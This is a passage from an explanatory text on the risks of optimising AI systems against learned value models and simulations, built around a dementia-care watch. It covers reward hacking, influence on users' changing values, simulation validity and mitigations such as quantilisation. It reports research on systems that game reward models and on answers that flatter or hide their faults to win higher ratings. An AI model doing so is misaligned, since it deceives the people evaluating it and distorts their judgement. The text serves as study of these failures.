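Designers can also learn a value model from examples, for instance by asking stakeholders to score several thousand simulated afternoons and fitting a formula to their answers. They would usually test it by measuring its average error on afternoons of the same kind. Karwowski and colleagues warn that a reward function can pass such a test and still lead to bad behaviour, because optimising against it changes which situations occur.

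A value model with a small average error can still be very wrong about a rare situation. Let $d(s)$ be the share of examples in which situation $s$ occurs, and $\delta$ the average error over all examples. The error in $s$ can be as large as $\delta / d(s)$ without pushing the average above $\delta$. Suppose the average error is 0.01 on a 100-point scale, and a situation makes up one example in 10,000. The model could then be wrong by 100 points about that situation. If a strategy can bring the situation about every day, the optimiser may choose that strategy, and the regret can be close to 100 points.

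Collecting more examples of the same kind helps only slowly. To be sure of an error below 1 point in the rare situation, the designers would need an average error below 0.0001. If a situation is missing from the examples, even an average error of zero doesn't limit the error there. The $2\varepsilon$ bound avoids this problem only because it relies on a limit on the largest error, which this kind of test doesn't measure.

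### Over-optimised reward models

The best-studied learned value models are the *reward models* that developers use to train chatbots. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which they prefer, and a language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. With too much of this training, the language model produces nonsensical text that still scores highly.

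The decline is hard to measure because people cannot rate millions of answers. In an early study of how the problem scales, Gao and colleagues therefore used a "gold standard" reward function in place of human judgement. They trained other reward models to imitate it, then trained language models against the imitations. As Karwowski and colleagues summarise the results, the gold-standard score first rose and then fell, and the decline was gentler with larger reward models and more training data. Better proxies therefore delayed or softened the decline in that study but did not prevent it.

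The language-model experiment by Laidlaw and colleagues follows the same design, with a large reward model serving as the truth and a smaller one as the proxy. Training without restraint lowered the median true score from 16.37 to 9.16. With the standard penalty for departing from the original model, the score rose to 16.81 at the best penalty strength they tried. The gain was therefore small compared with the loss of about 7.2 points from optimising too hard.

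The large reward model was itself only a stand-in for the truth. Laidlaw and colleagues left out the comparison with a language model trained on it because they found that enough optimisation could exploit this reward model too. Experiments of this design can therefore show that one model's scores diverge from another's, but not how satisfied people would be with the answers. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts the definition of a hackable proxy and proves that its corrected reward functions do not meet it. This guarantee is useful but modest, because a proxy falls outside the definition if optimising it does no worse than the reference strategy. A watch could pass the same test by being no worse than the care residents already had.

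An answer can earn a better rating from people by being more helpful, but also by flattering them, sounding authoritative or hiding its faults. In the last three cases, the system has changed the judgement that was supposed to evaluate it.

### Values that change

All the results on regret assume a fixed true value that the model may misrepresent. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They extend the Markov decision process with a parameter $\theta$ that represents everything affecting a person's evaluations, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Both time and the system's actions can change $\theta$. They call the problem *normatively ambiguous* if no strategy is best according to every $\theta$ that the person might come to have.

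Suppose a watch can give Mr. Alois directions at every corner, whether or not he is lost. At first he resents this, and each day of constant directions is worth −2 to him, while a day without them is worth 0. After 30 days he has stopped trying to find his own way, and each later day of constant directions is worth 1. If a system adds up his daily satisfaction, its total falls to −60 over the first 30 days and then rises by 1 a day. The total becomes positive after day 90 and reaches 275 by the end of the year. By the values he started with, the same year is worth −730.

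Nobody programmed the watch to change him, but his changing values are part of how the world works, and making him easier to satisfy is one way to get a high score. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for cases with two sets of values, where one action changes the person permanently and nothing happens by chance. A system that adds up momentary satisfaction and plans far enough ahead will cause the change if the best long-run average satisfaction is higher after the change than without it.

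A shorter planning horizon would prevent this in the example, since a watch that planned less than 90 days ahead would not influence him. But it can encourage other kinds of influence. Carroll and colleagues cite clickbait, which attracts readers at first but later makes them distrust the site, so only a system that plans far enough ahead has a reason to avoid it.

They compare eight objectives, which differ in whose evaluation counts. The third column applies each to Mr. Alois's year:

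| Objective | Values that score each day | Constant directions? | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those he has that day | Yes | Rewards making him easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | Those he has at the end | Yes | Ignores everything he wanted earlier |
| Initial reward | Those he had at the start | No | Locks in early values and may make him miserable later |
| Natural shifts | Those he would have had without the system | No | Gives up on improving his values beyond that course |
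| Constrained real-time | Those he has that day, but the system must not alter how they develop | No | May permit little except inaction |
| Myopic | Those he has that day, with no planning ahead | No | Still allows influence that pays off at once |
| Privileged | One set that designers consider correct | Depends on the set | Somebody has to choose the set |
| ParetoUD | All he might have; no set may rate the strategy worse than inaction | No | May permit nothing except inaction |

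Whether the "no" answers look right depends on the story behind the numbers. The same numbers would fit if Mr. Alois had found the watch confusing for a month, then learned to follow it and reached the garden alone for the first time in a year. Most people would then want him to have the directions, but a system following any of five of the objectives would withhold them. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the mathematical structure of a problem may not determine which influence is acceptable. That structure cannot distinguish learning from resignation unless somebody adds the distinction.

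Illness can change Mr. Alois's values even if the watch does not influence them. Early in his dementia, he may insist that nobody should know when he is lost. Two years later, being alone may frighten him, and he may be visibly relieved when a nurse comes. The initial-reward objective would keep the nurse away, like an advance directive followed to the letter. The real-time objective would send her, but would also reward the watch for bringing on this change in his values sooner.

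The natural-shifts objective seems to suit this case best, since it follows changes caused by the disease and disregards those caused by the device, but it has three problems. It requires a prediction of how he would have changed without the watch, which nobody can observe once he is wearing it. Life without the watch would also have influenced him, because nurses would have escorted him more often, and that might also have made him more dependent. Finally, following the changes a disease causes is not necessarily good for someone. If dementia makes him want to walk out into the snow at night, the fact that no device caused this wish is a poor reason to help him fulfil it.

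Carroll and colleagues used small constructed examples, which prove that each objective can fail but don't show how often it would fail in practice. They also assumed that the system knows every set of values a person could have and how each action would change that person's values. This assumption makes their conclusion stronger, because the objectives still conflict even with that knowledge and a perfect simulation. However, they think acceptable compromises may be possible, since people help one another through such changes without a theory of how to do it.

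For the watch, however, even the size of the regret depends on which of Mr. Alois's values we choose to measure it by. He loses 730 points from a year of constant directions if we use his original values, but if we use the values he would have after such a year, he loses 365 points from a year without constant directions.

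## How accurate the simulation must be

Even if the value model scores every simulated afternoon correctly, an optimiser can still pick a bad setting for the watch if the simulated afternoons differ from real ones. The *validity* of a simulation is how closely it matches reality in the respects that its use requires. Optimising requires more validity than examining a value model does, because an optimiser works with averages, so simulated events have to happen about as often as real ones.

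The study by Schicktanz and colleagues falls short of this standard, but they are confident that researchers can build models that meet it, because simulation has succeeded in much more complex situations. Their hope is reasonable, though success elsewhere depends partly on having records to check a simulation against, and such records are scarce in dementia care.

### The hint example with other success rates

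In the constructed example of one-minute hints and five-minute escorts, a minute spent lost and alone counts as much as 0.9 minutes of a nurse's time, and each hint works with probability 0.2. The first row of the table repeats the costs under those assumptions, in nurse-minutes per episode. The other rows change only how often hints really work:

| Hints before calling | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
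| Simulation: every hint works with probability 0.2 | 5.00 | 4.90 | 4.82 | 4.76 | 4.70 | 4.66 |
| Reality A: every hint works with probability 0.1 | 5.00 | 5.40 | 5.76 | 6.08 | 6.38 | 6.64 |
| Reality B: successive hints work with probability 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.025 | 5.00 | 3.90 | 3.84 | 4.03 | 4.31 | 4.63 |

In reality A, every extra hint makes the result worse, so calling a nurse at once is best. The five-hint watch, which ranks first in the simulation, comes to 6.64 nurse-minutes, compared with 5 for calling at once. The simulation's figure for calling at once is exact, because that setting never uses a hint. The simulation's error grows with each hint and reaches almost 2 nurse-minutes for the five-hint watch.

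In reality B, two hints are best, averaging 3.84 nurse-minutes per episode. The five-hint watch averages 4.63, close to the 4.66 that the simulation predicted. A home that installed the five-hint watch and measured this average would probably conclude that the simulation was accurate, even though the home would be losing 0.79 nurse-minutes per episode compared with using two hints. The measured and predicted figures are close because two errors in the simulation offset each other. Real residents who respond to hints recover sooner than simulated ones, but 40% of real episodes eventually need a nurse, compared with 33% in the simulation.

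Fitting the simulation to the average success rate wouldn't help either. In reality B, a five-hint watch gives about 2.92 hints per episode and resolves 60% of episodes, so about 20.5% of all hints work. A designer who counted hints and successes in the home's records would therefore get almost exactly the 0.2 the simulation already uses. To find the error, the designer would have to count first hints, second hints and so on separately. From those counts and the length of an escort, the designer could work out the cost of all six settings. A watch that always called a nurse at once would not produce these counts.

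The success rate of hints can fall even if residents don't get tired of them. Suppose each hint works with probability 0.4 for half of the residents and never works for the other half. The first hint then works in 20% of episodes. Hints never help a larger share of the residents who are still lost after that, so the second hint works only 15% of the time and the third about 11%. One hint is the best setting, with a cost of 4.90, compared with 5.98 for five hints. In the handwashing trials of COACH, one resident regularly ignored the system's prompts to use soap, which suggests that such differences between people are realistic.

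The more loss designers are willing to accept, the less accurately they need to know the success rate of hints. If all hints work equally often, they are worth giving when they work more than 18% of the time. To distinguish a true rate of 20% from 18% by two standard errors, designers would have to observe about 1,600 hints. If they would accept losing up to half a nurse-minute per episode, they would only need to rule out rates below about 15%, which would take about 290 hints. They would need more hints if most went to the same few residents, because one person's responses resemble each other.

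### An audit of the simulated nursing home

Shaukat and colleagues wrote their own simulation because existing ones either modelled healthy people or had disoriented people walk at random, which is not how they behave. The assumptions that matter most for the number of hints concern how often things happen and how people react:

| Assumption | How reality may differ | Likely effect on the best number of hints |
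|---|---|---|
| Wrong-turn rates come from eight people | Residents may go wrong more often | Fewer if hints help only briefly, more if nurses become overstretched |
| Every hint has the same chance of success | Success may fall from one hint to the next or differ between residents | Usually fewer |
| Residents never refuse a nurse's guidance | Some will refuse or resist | More |
| Nurses have no other work | They may arrive late or have to interrupt a task | More |
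| The watch detects disorientation with a fixed probability at each time step | Detection may be slower | Little |

Schicktanz's group took its wrong-turn rates from a study of indoor wayfinding in Rostock. The eight participants, four men and four women, had mild to moderate dementia and an average age of 73. They averaged 22.5 out of 30 on the Mini-Mental State Examination, a short test of memory and thinking. The residents of a particular home may be older and more impaired.

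More frequent wrong turns don't by themselves change the best number of hints, since they raise the cost of every setting in proportion. But a nurse takes the resident all the way to his destination, whereas a successful hint only puts him back on course. Suppose that a share $r$ of the residents whom a hint has helped get lost again before they arrive. A successful hint then saves $5(1 - r)$ nurse-minutes instead of 5, and hints are worth giving only if

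$$w < 5p(1 - r).$$

With $w = 0.9$ and $p = 0.2$, this requires $r$ to be below 10%. If $r$ is 20%, five hints cost 5.39, so calling at once is better.

Data from eight people can easily leave such a question open. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they took a wrong turn at 5% of junctions on average, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points across individuals. The 95% confidence interval for the average would run from about 1% to 9%. For a resident with two junctions left, the chance of getting lost again would be from about 2% to 18%. Five hints would be best at the lower end of that range, and none at the upper end.

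Refusals make a call to a nurse less useful. If one resident in five resists and the nurse needs ten extra minutes to persuade him, the average call takes 7 minutes of the nurse's time instead of 5. Hints are then worth giving if they work more than 13% of the time, instead of 18%. Residents may also ignore the watch, which would favour fewer hints. Shaukat's group planned to add simulated residents who become angry or frustrated and refuse help.

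Nurses with other work take longer to arrive, and the resident stays lost and alone while he waits. If the wait is five minutes, the penalty for a call is $5 + 5 \times 0.9 = 9.5$ nurse-minutes, and hints are worth giving if they work more than about 9.5% of the time.

Errors in different assumptions can cancel out, so correcting only one of them can make the recommendation worse. Suppose hints really work 10% of the time and nurses take five minutes to arrive, but the simulation assumes 20% and no delay. The simulation recommends five hints, which is also the best setting in reality, at 9.30 compared with 9.50 for calling at once. If the designers corrected only the success rate, the simulation would recommend calling at once, and the watch would perform slightly worse.

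Slow detection matters less for choosing among the six settings. The watch must detect that the resident is lost before it can give a hint or call anyone, so slower detection makes all six worse by about the same amount. It matters much more when a home is deciding whether to buy the watch at all.

### What the simulation has to match

A simulation can therefore be wrong about some things without misleading the optimiser, but it is hard to tell which. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, distinguish several standards of accuracy, from the strictest to the weakest:

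- *Trajectories.* Under every strategy of interest, whole courses of events have nearly the right probabilities. This is the ideal of a "digital twin", which an observer could not tell from the real thing.
- *Single steps.* In every relevant situation, each action leads to the next situation with nearly the right probability.
- *Values of strategies.* The expected score of every strategy of interest is nearly right.
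- *The best value.* Only the highest achievable score is nearly right.

The last standard is too weak for choosing a strategy. If a simulation reversed the scores of the six settings, giving the worst setting the best one's score and so on, the highest score would still be correct, but the optimiser would choose the worst setting. Getting the value of every strategy right is enough, because the argument that limited regret to $2\varepsilon$ for errors in the value model also applies to errors in the simulation.

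Meeting the third standard can be much easier than building a digital twin. Dann and colleagues give the example of a television showing static in the background. A simulation that leaves out the static is not an exact copy of the room, but it can still give every strategy the right value if the static affects nothing that earns a reward. What designers can safely leave out depends on the value model. A simulated nursing home doesn't need to include what is on television in the lounge if the only values are safety and nurses' time, but it does if residents' enjoyment counts too.

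Developers usually train a simulation to predict the next event as accurately as possible on average. As with value models, a small average error is not enough, because an optimiser may find a strategy that keeps repeating the one step the simulation gets wrong. Dann and colleagues therefore propose to choose the simulation $\hat M$ of the real environment $M$ by solving

$$\min_{\hat M} \max_{\pi} \left| V_\pi(M) - V_\pi(\hat M) \right|,$$

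where $V_\pi$ is the expected value of strategy $\pi$. An adversary looks for the strategy that the simulation misjudges most, and the developers then improve the simulation to reduce that error. Dann and colleagues prove that the adversary's search is itself an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem, in which the reward is the simulation's error at each step. In their experiments on control tasks, the method reduced prediction errors in the regions that mattered for choosing a strategy by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2.

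This is a good way to direct effort if data from the real environment are easy to collect. In a nursing home, however, the adversary might pick a strategy that leaves residents lost for an hour, because nobody has observed what happens then. Researchers could not ethically try that strategy to correct the simulation. They could instead exclude it from consideration, and the simulation would then no longer need to be accurate about it.

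### The simulation lemma

The *simulation lemma* is a standard result on how errors in single steps add up to an error in a strategy's value. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is $\gamma$. Let $\varepsilon_R$ be the largest error in the expected reward in any situation. Let $\varepsilon_T$ be the largest $L_1$ error in the transition probabilities, which means that one takes the difference between the real and simulated probability of each possible next situation and adds up the absolute values. For every strategy,

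$$\left|V_\pi - \hat V_\pi\right| \le \frac{\varepsilon_R}{1 - \gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon_T}{2(1 - \gamma)^2}.$$

Take $\gamma = 0.99$, an exact reward function and an $L_1$ error of 0.01. The simulation then assigns at most half a percentage point of probability to the wrong next situation at each step. No strategy can earn more than $1/(1 - 0.99) = 100$ in total. The bound is

$$\frac{0.99 \times 0.01}{2 \times 0.01^2} = 49.5,$$

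so even with such small errors at each step, the lemma allows the simulation to misjudge a strategy by almost half the scale.

The bound is so large because errors build up over time. According to *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the effect of transition errors grows with the square of the effective horizon. This horizon is $1/(1 - \gamma)$, roughly the number of steps that matter. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the same transition error gives a bound of only 0.45 on a scale of 10. Reward errors are less serious because their effect grows only in proportion to the horizon.

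The lemma is also pessimistic. As Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, explain, the usual proof lets the simulation misplace fresh probability at every step, and these amounts can eventually add up to more than the whole. They instead keep track of how far the real and simulated distributions still overlap. After $t$ steps, the overlap is at least $(1 - \varepsilon_T/2)^t$, which leads to

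$$\left|V_\pi - \hat V_\pi\right| \le \frac{1}{1 - \gamma} - \frac{1 - \varepsilon_R}{1 - \gamma(1 - \varepsilon_T/2)}.$$

In the example, this lowers the bound from 49.5 to about 33.1.

The bound cannot be made smaller without further assumptions. For example, a resident may in reality stay safe for ever and earn a reward of 1 at every step, while the simulation gives him a 0.5% chance per step of moving permanently to a state where he earns nothing. His true value is 100 and his simulated value is about 66.9, a difference exactly equal to the maximum the formula allows. Lobel and Parr also show that the regret from optimising in the simulation is at most twice the bound, here about 66 points out of 100.

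The lemma guarantees hardly anything for the watch. If hints work with probability 0.1 instead of 0.2, then 0.1 of probability moves from one outcome to another and the $L_1$ error is 0.2. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the original bound is 990 and the improved one is about 91, on a scale that only goes up to 100. Both bounds cover the worst possible environment with errors of that size in every situation, whereas in the hint example the error matters only while the watch is giving hints, and episodes are short. Calculating the regret for the actual decision gave 1.64 nurse-minutes, which is much more informative than either bound.

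A small prediction error can become a large one over a whole task. The imitation models that Laidlaw and colleagues built of Minecraft players predicted single actions well but were far worse than real players at building a house. Checking the models only one action at a time would not have revealed this.

A second version of the lemma in *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* adds a term for how much a strategy differs from the one in use when the data were collected. Records from a home where nurses always come quickly contain little information about residents who have been alone for half an hour. A simulation fitted to those records could be accurate for the existing routine but unreliable for a watch that waits through many hints, which is the kind of change the designers want to evaluate.

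### The optimiser's curse

Even if a simulation is as likely to underestimate a strategy's score as to overestimate it, the winning strategy's score will usually be too high. This is the *optimiser's curse*, and it is why a winning strategy needs a new score from fresh runs. If six strategies are equally good and the errors in their scores are independent and normally distributed, the highest score is on average about 1.27 standard errors too high. With 1,000 such strategies, the average excess is about 3.24 standard errors. Comparing more strategies therefore makes the winner's score less reliable unless the estimates also become more accurate.

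Rerunning the same simulation removes only the errors that come from chance. It repeats errors that come from wrong assumptions about residents or nurses, and only evidence from outside the simulation can show that these errors have made the score too high.

The 1.27 figure does not apply directly to the watch, because the errors in the scores of its six settings aren't independent. If hints work less often than the simulation assumes, the scores of all the settings that use hints are too good. The errors are closer to independent for a watch with different rules for different parts of the home, since the simulated results may be too good for the garden door and too bad for the corridor.

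The curse means that the chosen strategy tends to perform worse than estimated, but not that it is necessarily a bad choice. If all the estimates are equally uncertain and designers know nothing else about the strategies, the one with the highest score is still the best bet. Picking the highest score works less well when some estimates are much more uncertain than others. Suppose five familiar strategies are equally good, and their estimates each have a standard error of 0.1. A sixth, unfamiliar strategy is truly 0.5 points worse, but its estimate has a standard error of 1. It will have the highest estimated score about 27% of the time. If its standard error were also 0.1, it would almost never score highest. A search over many strategies therefore tends to favour those that the simulation represents worst.

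Robotics researchers know a closely related problem as *simulation optimisation bias*. A controller tuned on a limited set of simulated conditions scores better on those conditions than it will elsewhere, because the tuning has partly adapted it to their peculiarities. Reinforcement learning can make this worse. According to Dann's group, it will find and exploit even tiny inaccuracies in a simulator's physics or rules, and the resulting strategies may do very well in simulation and fail badly in reality. For example, a simulated robot might gain speed from a flaw in how the program calculates collisions. The six-setting watch has little room to exploit such flaws, but a system that can choose its words and actions freely has much more.

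### Simulated people with dementia

If an assistive system talks to people, its simulation must include people who can answer. Since 2025, several groups have used language models to simulate people with dementia, partly because recordings of real patients are scarce and sensitive.

Yuan, Hasnaeen and colleagues (2025) optimised a robot's strategy against such a simulated person in *Integrating Reinforcement Learning and AI Agents for Adaptive Robotic Interaction and Assistance*. The person has to complete tasks such as picking three items from a shopping list. At each step they can be forgetful, confused, angry or disengaged, in any combination, which gives 16 possible states. The robot can do nothing, encourage the person, ask a question as a cue, or give an instruction. A language model turns the person's state into speech and gestures, but a table of probabilities determines how the state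 changes. The researchers set those probabilities themselves, guided by earlier qualitative observations.

The optimised strategy earned an average reward of about 140, twice as much as choosing actions at random. However, parts of the strategy only reproduce assumptions the researchers built into the simulation. For example, the robot learned to encourage an angry person because, in the simulation, anger has a 5% chance of lasting another step if the robot gives encouragement, and otherwise never goes away while the person is working on a task. Any competent optimiser would find this rule, so the result is not evidence that encouragement calms real people.

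The strategy for a person who shows no difficulty is more doubtful. Of the three versions tested, the highest-scoring one asks the person a question such as "Is there anything missing?" It averaged 144.3, compared with 139.2 for giving an instruction and 133.5 for encouragement. In the simulation, a question prevents forgetfulness and confusion from starting and has no effect on anger, so an unnecessary one can do little harm. Real people may react differently, since unneeded prompts from COACH irritated some residents who were trying to wash their hands.

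Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that higher rewards in simulation need not mean better care. They judged the conversations themselves and found them reasonable, and they planned evaluations by dementia experts and people with Alzheimer's disease. Until such tests take place, the comparison between 144.3 and 139.2 applies only to the simulation and its table of probabilities.

Expert ratings can show whether simulated behaviour looks realistic. In *An Interactive LLM-Based Simulator for Dementia-Related Activities of Daily Living* (Gangaraju, Wung and colleagues, 2026), 14 people with relevant expertise, mainly researchers and clinicians, played the caregiver in conversations with a simulated patient. They chose a stage of dementia, a care setting and an activity such as taking medicine, and rated each of the patient's responses for realism. The 112 responses averaged roughly 3.5 to 4 on a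 five-point scale. Ratings sometimes dropped sharply in the middle of a conversation, which suggests that an otherwise believable simulation occasionally broke down.

The participants also commented on 20 responses. Nine comments concerned how the patient carried out the task, such as planning several steps ahead when someone at that stage probably couldn't. In five, participants said that the patient was too compliant and should have shown more refusal or anxiety, and in four, that a real person would have needed more prompting. Because comments were optional, they don't show how common these faults were among all 112 responses. But the complaint about compliance also applies to the nursing-home simulation, which assumes that residents never refuse guidance. An assistant optimised against patients who are too cooperative will look more effective than it is and get little practice in dealing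 with refusal.

A high realism rating is also weaker evidence than optimisation requires. An expert who sees a simulated patient accept a pill can judge whether a real person might do so, but not whether real people do so 60% or 90% of the time. If simulated patients accepted pills far too often, each response could still be rated as realistic, and the optimiser could choose the wrong strategy. Gangaraju and colleagues treat their study as an early step towards a validated simulation, and the ratings suit that purpose well because they help to identify unrealistic responses.

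Using language models as judges adds another source of error. Song, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DemMA*, trained a language model to play patients with nine types of dementia, including their gestures, facial expressions and tone of voice. Dementia experts and three language models then rated it and three simpler simulations on a scale up to 5:

| Simulation | Fidelity according to experts | Fidelity according to language models |
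|---|---|---|
| Background profile only | 1.80 | 1.67–2.01 |
| Description of symptoms added | 2.20 | 1.95–2.38 |
| Trained on dialogues only | 3.10 | 2.90–3.00 |
| DemMA | 3.70 | 4.15–4.29 |

Experts and language models ranked the four simulations in the same order, so the language models were useful for comparing them. The language models' scores were close to the experts' for the three simpler simulations, but about half a point too high for DemMA, which ranked first. One possible reason is that language models wrote DemMA's training dialogues and a language model decided which of them to keep, so the simulation may have learned to produce dialogue that language models rate highly. Someone who used the language models' scores to decide when a simulated patient was good enough would stop improving it too early.

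Song and colleagues avoided using sensitive patient data by training on 2,709 synthetic dialogues. Four experts checked that the dialogues suited the type and stage of dementia. This check makes gross errors less likely, but it does not establish how often real patients do any of the things depicted. "Pushing caregiver away" accounts for 4.3% of the labelled movements, a figure that comes from the language models that generated and labelled the dialogues. An optimiser would still treat that figure as a fact about patients when deciding how insistently an assistant should offer help.

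## Choosing a strategy when both models are in doubt

A designer who trusts neither the value model nor the simulation still has to choose how many hints the watch gives. Several methods avoid relying on a single pair of models, but each depends on its own assumption, such as that the truth lies within a given range or that the ordinary care on record does little harm on average.

### Sensitivity analysis

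The simplest precaution is to repeat the optimisation with different inputs and check whether the same strategy scores best. Shaukat's group proposed this for value models, and it works equally well for behaviour models.

In the constructed example of one-minute hints and five-minute escorts, hints are worth giving if $w < 5p$, where $w$ is the weight of a minute spent lost and $p$ is the chance that a hint works. The best setting is therefore:

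| Weight of a lost minute | Hints work 10% of the time | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Five hints | Five hints | Five hints |
| 0.9 | None | Five hints | Five hints |
| 1.2 | None | None | Five hints |

If everyone agrees that the weight is 0.4 or less, nobody needs to find out which of these success rates is right. If the weight is about 0.9, the choice of strategy depends on the success rate, so a trial of hints would help more than further interviews about values.

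Designers have to vary the inputs together as well as one at a time. Suppose they start with a weight of 0.7 and a success rate of 0.2, which favours five hints. Raising the weight to 0.9 or lowering the success rate to 0.15 doesn't change the answer alone, but doing both does, because 0.9 is more than $5 \times 0.15 = 0.75$.

The choice of inputs matters too. Shaukat and colleagues kept the success rate of hints at 0.2 throughout their experiment, but in the constructed example this rate is the input most likely to change the answer.

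When the winner stays the same across every plausible combination, the designers can stop there. When it changes, they need a rule for choosing.

### Expected value, worst case and minimax regret

Suppose the designers have settled on a weight of 0.9 but don't know whether hints work 20% or 10% of the time. The table gives costs and regrets in nurse-minutes per episode.

| Hints before calling | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
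|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret if hints work 20% of the time | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Regret if hints work 10% of the time | 0 | 0.40 | 0.76 | 1.08 | 1.38 | 1.64 |
| Highest possible cost | 5.00 | 5.40 | 5.76 | 6.08 | 6.38 | 6.64 |
| Expected cost with probability 0.83 on 20% | 5.000 | 4.985 | 4.980 | 4.982 | 4.989 | 4.999 |

The *worst-case rule* picks the setting with the lowest maximum cost, which is no hints. *Minimax regret* picks the setting with the lowest maximum regret. This is also no hints, with a regret of at most 0.34, compared with 1.64 for five hints.

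*Expected value* requires a probability for each success rate. With probability 0.83 on 20%, the average chance that a hint works is 18.3%, just above the break-even rate of 18%. A failed hint is evidence that hints work poorly in this home, so the chance falls to about 18.1% after one failure and about 17.9% after two. The watch should therefore stop after two hints and call a nurse, whereas five hints would be best if the success rate were known to be 18.3%. Two hints is the best setting here even though it wouldn't be the best if either success rate were known to be correct.

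This rule depends on a probability that the designers may have no good way to estimate. Calling at once is best if the probability of the higher rate is below 0.80, and five hints are best if it is above about 0.87. A designer who estimates it at 0.8, give or take 0.1, could end up choosing any of the six settings. The settings differ very little in expected loss in this range, but the possible losses are larger. Giving two hints loses 0.76 nurse-minutes per episode if hints work 10% of the time.

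The worst-case rule needs no probabilities, but it can give up large benefits to avoid small losses. Suppose the two possible success rates were 15% and 40%. The rule would still select no hints, because each hint makes the outcome slightly worse at 15%, but at 40% this would waste 2.54 nurse-minutes per episode. Minimax regret would select three hints, which at either rate would lose at most 0.39 nurse-minutes per episode compared with the best choice.

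Minimax regret has the odd feature that adding an option can change which existing option it selects, even if the new one is not selected. In the original example, it selects no hints. If the manufacturer adds settings of up to 20 hints, the selection changes to one hint. In the case where hints work 20% of the time, 20 hints would cost only 4.51, which raises the regret of giving none from 0.34 to 0.49. One hint now has the smallest maximum regret, 0.40, because of a 20-hint setting that few people would want.

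All of these methods are harder to apply to doubt about the value model. If two value models differ only in the weight of a lost minute, one can average the weights. But if one model scores afternoons from 0 to 100 and another counts minutes, averaging them or comparing their worst cases or regrets requires an exchange rate between the models, much like the one needed between two people's scores.

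### Treating the written objective as evidence

Designers usually write an objective with particular situations in mind. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) propose that a system should treat the objective as evidence of what the designers wanted, but only in those situations.

Suppose the designers developed the watch for a home on one floor and gave every lost minute the same weight. They might have thought stairs harmless or never thought about them. The same objective would have satisfied them either way, because the home had no stairs. If a household with stairs then buys the watch, the written objective is no evidence that a minute lost beside the stairs is as harmless as any other.

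The method expresses this as a probability. Let $\tilde w$ be the weights the designers wrote, $w^*$ the weights they intended, and $\phi(\tau)$ the measured features of a course of events, such as minutes lost in each area. Then

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}\left[w^{*\top}\phi(\tau) \mid \tilde w\right]\right),$$

where the expectation covers what happens in the original environment when a system optimises $\tilde w$, and $\beta$ measures how good the designers are at writing objectives. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible $w^*$. According to *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), the intended objectives may include some that the designers had no means of writing down, as long as the system starts with a prior over them.

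Hadfield-Menell and colleagues combine this with worst-case planning. They draw a sample of weights from the resulting distribution and choose the behaviour that does best under the least favourable weights in the sample. If a lost minute beside the stairs might have a weight of 0.9 or 10, the loss from giving five hints there could be 4.66 or 35.25 nurse-minutes. The loss from calling at once is 5 under either weight, so the watch would call at once.

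"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method in a simulated landscape of dirt, grass and targets. The designer's objective sent a robot to a target and discouraged it from crossing grass. The test maps also contained lava, which the designer had forgotten. A robot that took the objective literally often drove through the lava, while one that used inverse reward design mostly went round it. This worked even when the robot had no category for lava and saw only 50 numerical readings for each square. Results were much worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target, because it sometimes labelled lava as a target.

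The drawback is that the robot avoids anything new, including things the designer would have liked, such as the pot of gold in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example. Similarly, the watch might steer residents away from a new garden.

Worst-case planning also depends on an arbitrary zero point. If all scores are measured relative to calling a nurse, calling always scores zero, and the planner chooses a hint only if it scores better under every set of weights in the sample. With a different zero point, the planner could choose the hint given the same sample. In preliminary tests, setting zero at the robot's average behaviour in the original environment worked best, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the right choice to vary from case to case.

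The method can also discard information that the designers meant to convey. When hints work 20% of the time, every weight below 1 leads to five hints, so a written weight of 0.9 is evidence of little more than a true weight below 1. If the watch moves to a home where hints work 10% of the time, the break-even weight falls to 0.5. A watch that took 0.9 literally would call at once, but one using inverse reward design would be unsure whether the true weight is above 0.5. That uncertainty is sensible if the designers picked 0.9 because the watch behaved well with it, but a mistake if they chose it by asking residents and nurses how they would trade their minutes.

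### Choosing from the better part of ordinary behaviour

*Quantilisation*, which Jessica Taylor proposed, limits how hard a system optimises. It starts with a *base distribution*, the probability of each action in ordinary behaviour, such as that of experienced carers. A quantiliser ranks these actions by score, keeps the best fraction $q$ (the top 10% when $q = 0.1$) and picks one of them at random, weighted by their base probabilities. With $q = 1$ it imitates ordinary behaviour, and as $q$ approaches zero it becomes an optimiser restricted to actions that people sometimes take.

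If $D(a)$ is the probability of action $a$ in ordinary behaviour, the quantiliser's probability $Q(a)$ is at most $D(a)/q$. Suppose each action has a hidden cost $c(a) \ge 0$ that the score ignores. Then

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a).$$

The expected hidden harm of choosing from the top 10% is therefore at most ten times that of ordinary behaviour. Suppose carers do something disastrous once in 1,000 cases, with a hidden harm of 1,000, and their other actions have no hidden harm. Their average hidden harm is 1. If the disastrous action has the highest score, an optimiser takes it every time, and its average hidden harm is 1,000. The quantiliser takes it at most once in 100 cases, so its average is at most 10. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of Taylor's work, reports that no other strategy with the same limit on hidden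 harm does better.

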